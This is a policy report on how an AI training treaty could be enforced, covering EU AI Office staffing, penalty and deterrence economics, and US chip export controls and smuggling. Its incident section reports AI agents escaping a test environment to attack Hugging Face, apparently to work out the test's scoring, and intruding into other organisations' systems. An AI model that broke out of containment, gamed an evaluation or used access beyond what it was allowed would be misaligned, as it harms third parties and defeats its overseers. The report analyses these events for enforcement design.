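The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, far fewer than 200. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number at 36 just before the evaluation powers took effect, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* counted 37. The responsible commissioner, in a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gave a figure of over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. That unit and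 a second one, which handles regulation and compliance, had 71 people in total and expected about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

| Body | Staff and money | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff, some 40 of them in the safety unit | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | No |
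| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably dozens of staff; Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | No reliable public figure for AI inspectors | Yes, for services offered to the public |

The EU has inspection powers but fewer specialists than Britain, which lacks those powers. The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement with their developers. In China, Article 19 of the 2023 generative AI measures obliges companies to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Officials had registered more than 600 generative AI services by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration shares this work with its provincial offices, which makes its capacity hard to estimate. Much of the work concerns content rather than computing power.

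If all 40 people in the EU's safety unit visited data centres full-time, they could make 800 of the 4,000 visits in the example. Their actual job is to supervise a much smaller number of developers, but testing a frontier model properly takes far more than 10 person-days. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

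The office has had trouble hiring. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, tportal reported, and the person appointed in January 2026 was a career official who had worked on telecommunications, with no direct experience in AI safety. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames the slow recruitment largely on EU pay scales, which cannot match private AI salaries. The office has still attracted some good people, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names recruits from Oxford, Google and the UK's institute. Hiring from the UK's institute shows a problem for a treaty with many parties, because governments that all need inspectors at once will hire from each other.

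### Relying on what companies supply

The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

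Letters are a reasonable start for a small office, since 30 of them cost less than one evaluation. The threat of a fine for misleading answers should discourage lies, but it does little about problems the company has not noticed. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official told Soares (2026) that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argued in the same article that the office should use its powers early, because the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

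### Who knew first in the 2026 incidents

AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026. Regulators do not appear to have been the first to discover any of the incidents below.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded that its own agents had probably done it only on 20 July, at least four days after Hugging Face learned of the attack.

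Early press accounts, including Stan's, described an attempt to cheat on the test. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked. A regulator would have needed a similar investigation and OpenAI's records to establish this.

The EU's new powers might not have helped even if they had taken effect a month earlier. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* finding that it was unclear whether the AI Act could be enforced in the case of the break-in, because the Act exempts testing before release. An agency policing training runs would need authority over the period before release.

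At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April. The government of a country where this happened could therefore have gone three months without hearing about it from the company.

There was also a long delay before OpenAI told the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had intruded into Australia's Medicare statistics service in June. OpenAI knew about the intrusion in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, at least 72 days after it happened and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI knew.

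A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the second part of the delay. California's SB 53, for example, generally gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. To learn of the intrusion in June, a government would have needed an inspector with direct access to OpenAI's logs and the skill to notice that an agent was connecting to a computer it had no permission to use.

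## Penalties and deterrence

Finding a forbidden training run does little good if the company would gladly pay the fine and start another. The usual way of thinking about this comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), he treated offenders as people who weigh gains against risks, much as investors do. For a company that cares only about its average return, a violation pays when

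expected gain > probability of punishment × size of punishment

A company that expects to gain $10 million by breaking the law and faces a 10% chance of a $50 million fine has a financial incentive to break it, because the expected fine is only $5 million. The government can deter the company by raising the fine above $100 million or the chance of punishment above 20%. Raising fines costs the state almost nothing, while inspectors are expensive, so the model seems to imply that the state should set very large fines and employ few inspectors.

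### Where the model fails

Fines do little to deter a company that expects a forbidden model to give it a lasting lead over every competitor. That lead could be worth most of the industry's future profits, more than any court could take from the company. Its managers may also believe that if they obey the law, a rival will train the model instead and they will lose the business anyway.

A company near bankruptcy is also hard to deter because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up has $5 million left and will close in six months without a better model. It can afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $840,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A fine of $1 billion would be no worse for its owners than a fine of $5 million.

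Becker wanted to minimise the combined cost of crime and law enforcement, which means tolerating some crime. That is reasonable for offences whose victims can be compensated. But a fine cannot retrieve the copies of a dangerous model, and if the MIRI treaty is right about superintelligence, there might be no courts left to impose one. To prevent harm of this kind, the state has to stop the training run rather than rely on punishing the developer afterwards.

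### Maximum penalties in current law

The EU penalties below come from the European Commission's *Article 101*. The US penalties come from Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* and the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*. *Penalties*, from the US export-control office (BIS), gives the inflation-adjusted civil fine for export violations as of January 2025.

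| Law | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentional or negligent breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including refusal of documents or access | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Failing to publish documents or report incidents, making false statements, breaking the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
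| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus failing to have an independent audit | As in New York; from January 2027, also $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement |
| US export law, criminal | Wilful violations | $1 million; for individuals, also 20 years in prison |
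| US export law, civil | Any violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher; loss of licences and export rights |

None of these laws punishes a company for training too large a model. Under the three state laws, a developer that publishes a weak safety framework, keeps to it and reports its incidents owes no fine. The main fines also apply only to large developers, so the failing start-up would not face them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

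Legislators greatly reduced the state fines before the laws took effect. California cut its maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, which called the resulting stakes "modest", said the governor had pressed for the reduction.

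SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied the fine to the cost of the computation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives SB 1047's maximum fines as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which SB 53 begins to apply, would cost about $84 million at $3 per chip-hour. The maximum fines for such a run would have been about $8.4 million for a first violation and $25 million for later ones.

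### A worked example

In May 2026 Anthropic reported an annual run rate of $47 billion, the revenue it would earn in a year if sales stayed at their current level. If this were its turnover, the maximum EU fine, at 3% of turnover, would be $1.41 billion. With a 50% chance of punishment, the expected fine would be about $0.7 billion.

Ben Cottier and colleagues projected in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, so the expected fine would raise the cost of such a run by up to 70%. This might stop a marginal project, but probably not one the company considered essential to its future. If the run raised revenue by 10% for one year, the extra $4.7 billion would be more than three times the maximum fine, though the company would spend some of it on serving customers.

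A 50% chance of punishment is a high estimate. At the 8% chance from the earlier example of random inspections, the expected fine would be only $113 million. The maximum fine would also be lower, because Article 101 bases it on turnover from the preceding financial year and Anthropic has grown very quickly. A company with a turnover of $5 billion in that year could be fined at most $150 million.

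### Prison and proof of intent

An executive whose shares will be worth a fortune if the model succeeds may order a violation despite the risk of a fine, because the company pays it and most of the loss falls on other shareholders. A prison sentence is harder to shift to others. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a Californian businessman, partly under export law, over servers allegedly smuggled to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

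To prove a wilful violation, American prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. That can be difficult to show in a large company, where an engineer may know the size of a training run and a lawyer may know the legal limit without either telling the other. Some public-health offences do not require such proof. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem. His fine was $250. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

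A similar offence for the heads of licensed AI developers would give them a strong reason to ask how large their training runs are. Courts would probably not allow long sentences without proof of intent, but even a few months in jail could matter more to an executive than a fine on the company.

Prosecutors can also charge the company itself. Since 1909 American courts have held a company criminally liable when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. British prosecutors traditionally had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind", but Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes in 2023.

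AI agents complicate any offence that depends on intent. OpenAI referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed" in its account of the Hugging Face attack, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If an agent started a forbidden training run by itself, prosecutors might find no guilty employee. The negligence standard in Article 101 would suit this case better, because the Commission would only have to show that the company supervised its agents carelessly.

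### Stopping the company's work

The US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can cut a company off from American technology without hearing its side first. According to BIS, a temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days and is renewable. While it is in force, other businesses may not take part in export transactions with the company. In April 2018 BIS imposed a seven-year ban on the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer ZTE for lying about how it had disciplined staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American components and announced within weeks that it had stopped its main operations. Revoking a domestic data-centre licence could have a similar effect on an American developer.

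After a criminal conviction, US export law also lets the government take property used in the crime. At the price MIRI uses, about $31,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s are worth about $310 million. That is less than a quarter of the maximum fine in the Anthropic example, but a developer whose chips were taken would also lose months of work while it waited for new ones.

Confiscating the gain can deter more than raising the fine. If the state takes the whole gain whenever it catches a violator, breaking the law pays only when

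probability of escape × gain > probability of punishment × fine

If officials took the gain from a forbidden run as well as imposing a $1.41 billion fine, a violator with a 50% chance of being punished would expect to profit only if the gain exceeded $1.41 billion, instead of $0.7 billion. At a 90% chance, the gain would have to exceed $12.7 billion. To take the gain, officials would have to delete the model as well as recover the profits. The Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2021, when it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete models it had trained on improperly obtained photographs. Deletion would not work if someone had kept a copy.

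Courts can also order a company to stop before it does more harm. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). If a company defies such an order, a judge can hold it in contempt, fine it daily and jail the managers responsible. But a court usually has to hear evidence and argument before issuing an order, which may take longer than the training run the order is meant to stop.

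California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, under general unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000.

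California courts sometimes count violations much more broadly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications about medical implants. Still, the orders California wants may matter more than the fines. The state has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

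### Paying whistleblowers

California and Illinois protect employees of AI companies from retaliation for reporting dangers, but their frontier AI laws offer no rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. The maximum first fine in any of the three states would fall just short of that threshold. At those rates, a $1.41 billion fine would earn an informant between $141 million and $423 million, enough to compensate an engineer for losing a career.

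In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found evidence that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. In their sample, employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where informants can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, and 14% in industries without such rewards. The gap is large, though other differences between the industries may explain part of it.

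### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime gives little support for relying on enormous fines and few inspectors. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review that mostly covers crimes by individuals, Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

There are fewer studies of companies, but their findings are similar. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested the deterrence model on 410 Australian nursing homes in 1991. Managers who thought state inspectors were likely to detect violations complied somewhat better, but the expected severity of punishment made no clear difference. A 2014 review of corporate crime by Sally Simpson and colleagues found that laws or punishments used alone had little consistent effect. Combining measures such as inspections, penalties and advice worked better.

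Fines can still work if companies see regulators using them. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Much of the improvement came at mills that had not been fined, apparently because they concluded that the regulator was serious.

These findings should apply fairly well to chip registers and incident reports, which companies have to keep accurate year after year. They are weaker evidence about a single training run on which a company's future depends. Nursing homes and paper mills expect to face the same inspectors again, and no violation could earn them enough to make future penalties unimportant.

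### Why governments spare important companies

American prosecutors became more cautious about seeking convictions against large companies after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 28,000 American employees. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into the energy company Enron, and it went out of business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

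Prosecutors now often use deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file charges but promise to drop them after a few years if the company pays, reforms and obeys the law. Boeing, a major military supplier, signed one in 2021 after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but the next year it made another deal, and a judge dismissed the case. Boeing paid large sums but avoided a conviction, which could have threatened its government contracts.

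Foreign policy can also shorten a punishment. The ban on ZTE was due to last seven years, but President Trump intervened during trade talks with China and the Commerce Department lifted it after about three months. ZTE paid a further $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

A company that expects leniency will give the penalty less weight. If Anthropic in the earlier example saw only a 50% chance that officials would impose the full fine after catching it, the expected fine would fall from $0.7 billion to $0.35 billion. Leading AI developers have some reason to expect leniency. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, Trump has opposed slowing AI development and tried to block state safety laws. Governments also want these companies' models for their own work.

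California also depends heavily on AI companies. They attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Half of this was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the investment helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI. At least eight other states were already suing the company over its chatbot, the Associated Press reported.

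Leniency is harder to arrange when a company has to persuade several independent prosecutors. The New York and Illinois laws partly lose this advantage because only the attorney general can sue for the new penalties. A federal treaty statute could have the same weakness nationwide if it left all enforcement to one department that answered to the president.

Companies sometimes lobby for stronger rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and testing. It had opposed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. A large developer risks little by supporting a law with a $1 million fine, but monitoring during training would be a real burden.

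### Reputation, insurance and market access

Companies also obey laws that regulators rarely enforce, partly to protect their reputations, but how much a violation damages a company's reputation depends on who gets hurt. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) found that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff and two other co-authors found that companies lost about as much market value as they faced in legal costs, with no sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Investors punish companies that deceive them, but seem to care less about harm to others. A secret training run mainly endangers people other than investors, so investors might not punish the company much beyond the fine.

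Insurers can make companies safer by inspecting them and refusing to cover bad risks, as they have done with steam boilers since the nineteenth century. They would help less against deliberate treaty violations, because courts often do not let insurance pay for intentional wrongdoing. A government could still require insurance as a condition of a training licence, as the United States does for nuclear reactors, to give insurers an interest in how carefully companies test their models.

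Access to markets is probably the strongest of these incentives for a company that sells its models. If a fifth of the $47 billion in the Anthropic example came from Europe, losing that market would cost $9.4 billion a year, more than six times the maximum fine. The threat would have much less effect on a company that planned to use the forbidden model only for its own research.

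## Export controls on AI chips as a test of enforcement

Since October 2022 the United States has used licences, inspectors and penalties, the tools an AI treaty would need, to try to keep advanced chips out of China. Conditions are unusually favourable because a few companies design and assemble the hardware, a single server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the government has experienced investigators and can threaten long prison sentences. If many chips reach China anyway, governments with fewer advantages should expect to do worse.

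### How the control works

The Commerce Department decides which chips to control partly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The controls on the most powerful data-centre chips begin at 4,800.

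An American company that wants to sell such chips to a buyer in China needs a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Officials used to refuse applications by default. In January 2026 they began to consider applications for some advanced chips case by case, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The new rule, in the Federal Register (2026), caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

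For sales to most other countries, the rules depend mainly on who will use the chips. Until November 2026, an American manufacturer could usually ship to a Malaysian data-centre company without a licence, provided the company was not headquartered in China and the manufacturer did not know that the chips would end up in China. The restriction still applies after delivery. If the Malaysian company later sells its chips to a buyer in Shenzhen, American law treats the sale as a re-export and requires a licence, even though neither party is American.

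BIS tests some of these arrangements through end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. It carried out more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee. BIS processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024. Both numbers cover everything the agency controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so the number of visits to AI data centres must be far lower than 1,400.

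### Charges, pleas and an open investigation

In a joint statement in mid-November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said that 17 people had been charged in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration, involving chips worth billions of dollars. The largest cases have not reached a verdict. The departments also claimed that fines had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but this figure covers all export-control cases, and they gave no amounts.

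| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and his company, Hao Global | 1,776 H100s, believed to have reached China | Guilty plea; Hsu was awaiting sentence when prosecutors announced the case |
| Yuan and Gong, alleged members of the same network | No separate figure | Charged |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (the Super Micro-linked case) | About $2.5 billion in servers bought; at least $510 million in servers allegedly diverted within weeks | Charged in March 2026; Liaw has pleaded not guilty |
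| Lui | More than $300 million in servers | Arrested and charged in October 2026 |
| Megaspeed | No official figure | Criminal investigation, no charges |

The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives the status of the first two cases. According to the department, prosecutors in the Lui case allege false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and an FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government.

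The largest case to produce charges is linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker of arranging for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use and then send them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say $510 million worth were diverted, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Chang was a fugitive when the department announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company pointed out in *Super Micro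 Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

Prosecutors also allege that the group filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas before an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and later used some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. If this is true, counting machines and reading serial numbers is a weak test. Treaty inspectors would need the right to switch on the servers and run computations on the chips, and a national agency could make that right a condition of its licences.

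The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has taken much longer. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police the same month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation. Roughly two years after the inquiry began, no charges have followed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Huang left in August 2025.

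The reasons for the slow progress are in dispute. The *New York Times* reported that Commerce halted its inquiry and passed it to Justice after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, citing the agreement of senior Commerce officials. Commerce replied that those officials had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gives both accounts and notes that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk.

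Nvidia's political standing makes the dispute harder for outsiders to settle. Sources in The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* describe the company as a witness in these investigations, not a target. The attorney general has said he has no reason to call it anything but "a good corporate citizen". President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down in November over a personal relationship with Alice Huang (they are not related). Nothing public shows that this support affected the investigation, but a treaty partner watching a similar case would have trouble telling whether investigators faced a difficult case or were reluctant to pursue it.

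Nvidia stopped the sales more than a year before the public learned of the criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a supplier can cut off a customer without waiting for a government listing. Because so few companies sell advanced chips, an agency that persuades one of them to stop can achieve more, and faster, than prosecutors can. But this method depends on the judgement of a company that earns money from the sales.

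### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best public estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the same flow in two ways. The first starts with chips that court papers and press investigations describe as leaving lawful supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. The researchers reduced this total for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling. Their middle assumption is that a quarter of diverted chips are detected. This method gives a median of about 530,000.

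The second method works from the market inside China, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 the researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers and reached a median of about 700,000 chips. To combine the two results, they averaged thousands of simulated outcomes, with more weight on the first method. The combined median is closer to the higher figure because both methods allow for a small chance of very large totals.

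The range is wide because the main inputs are uncertain. The Super Micro-linked case and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the first method, or 89%, and no court has ruled on either. The Megaspeed figure comes from press reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 might have gone to China or been in storage, and Epoch AI allows that none may have been smuggled. The assumed detection rate draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

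Other estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. A 2025 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer-based method from that report.

Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the Super Micro-linked case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is plausible for one route among several. But two countries' customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips.

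MIRI's draft treaty requires registration of clusters with more than 16 chips. The estimated total would fill between 18,000 and 100,000 clusters of 16, with a median of about 41,000. Most of these chips are probably in larger data centres, but if the same quantity disappeared inside one country, a register could miss that many small sites.

The controls look more successful when smuggling is measured against the world's computing power than against China's. Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so the great majority of chips stayed in lawful channels, but they make up roughly a third of China's. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that favours more money for BIS, says the controls have hampered China's access to advanced hardware. Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled servers, which they would be unlikely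 to do if legal supplies were plentiful. However, Epoch AI estimates that the annual quantity of smuggled chips tripled between 2024 and 2025.

A treaty on training runs could tolerate much less leakage than an export control. The export control is meant to keep China behind, so every chip stopped helps a little. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s can complete a training run above MIRI's ceiling in 12 days, and 660,000 chips would supply 660 such clusters.

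### The agency that enforces the controls

The staff who police AI chip exports also handle many other goods. The average BIS enforcement agent had 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). An agent who divided 220 working days equally among them would have less than five days a year for each. Investigating a scheme as large as the one prosecutors allege in the Super Micro-linked case would take a whole team.

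Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of $44 million but less than the $303 million it requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The agency's whole budget is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro-linked indictment. For fiscal 2027 it has asked for $450 million, including funds for 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

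Officers posted abroad are the scarcest enforcement staff. BIS had 12 in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), while the figure in the House amendment is 11. If 11 officers made the 1,400 checks of fiscal 2024, each averaged about 127, often across several countries. Kessler's testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), proposed raising the overseas staff from 25 to 65 and the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669.

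These increases would bring the enforcement unit's staff well above the 200 inspectors in the earlier example of 2,000 data centres visited twice a year. But that example covered only visits, and BIS staff also trace shipments, build criminal cases and monitor exports to Russia and Iran, so an AI treaty agency could not simply borrow them.

### Renting chips in another country

For years, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could apparently rent them abroad. An October 2023 rule restricted exports to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this included a Chinese customer of a foreign data centre. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips in the following years, many to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS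 had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around the export controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre giving such customers access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. The rule adds together the capacity of linked sites. It exempts computing that customers use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

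The supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier therefore cannot avoid liability by failing to ask.

The most important change for a treaty is that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting more than the permitted capacity to a Chinese company, it needs American permission, even if it bought the chips lawfully for another purpose. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An agency therefore has to monitor how owners use their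 chips, as it would under a treaty, and can no longer rely only on records of the original sale.

A Chinese customer can still do substantial training below the threshold. On MIRI's assumptions, 760 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The threshold is nearly 50 times the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered. A limit this high is reasonable for a rule meant to deny China very large training runs, but it would not enforce a treaty ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

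The legal basis of the new rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed new authority. Congress has not passed it. BIS now also maintains that the October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which surprised companies that had relied on its earlier advice. BIS's announcement states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government. A company facing a penalty would use each of these points in court.

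### Help from Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

American agents have no right to enter a building in Singapore, so they could visit Megaspeed only with local cooperation. Since February 2025, Singapore has been conducting its own investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases. According to Mint, its Home Affairs Ministry said in November 2026 that there was too little evidence to establish that Alice Huang had committed the suspected offences. That finding concerns Singapore's law and does not settle whether anyone broke American export rules.

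Singapore also depends on the United States in its own investigation, which includes Super Micro. The ministry complained that the company had given only limited help. The ministry had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI to secure more. Super Micro said that it had been responsive to Singapore, that it had fully cooperated with American and Taiwanese officials, and that Megaspeed had never been its customer.

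Taiwan matters because manufacturers assemble and ship servers there. In the Super Micro-linked case, many of the servers allegedly passed through the company's Taiwanese facilities, and two of the three defendants are citizens of Taiwan. Malaysia has many of the data centres, including Megaspeed's. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The import disclosures would give Malaysia the beginnings of a national chip register.

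The new American rule puts pressure on such governments. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. When deciding on applications, BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls and works with American investigators. Commerce has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

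### What would change under a treaty

The largest difference is that China would have to help. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them openly; CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. China's foreign ministry called the American action over Megaspeed an abuse of export controls, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore cloud company Megaspeed*. If China joined a treaty requiring every party to register its chips, its police could close these shops and question their suppliers, which American agents cannot do.

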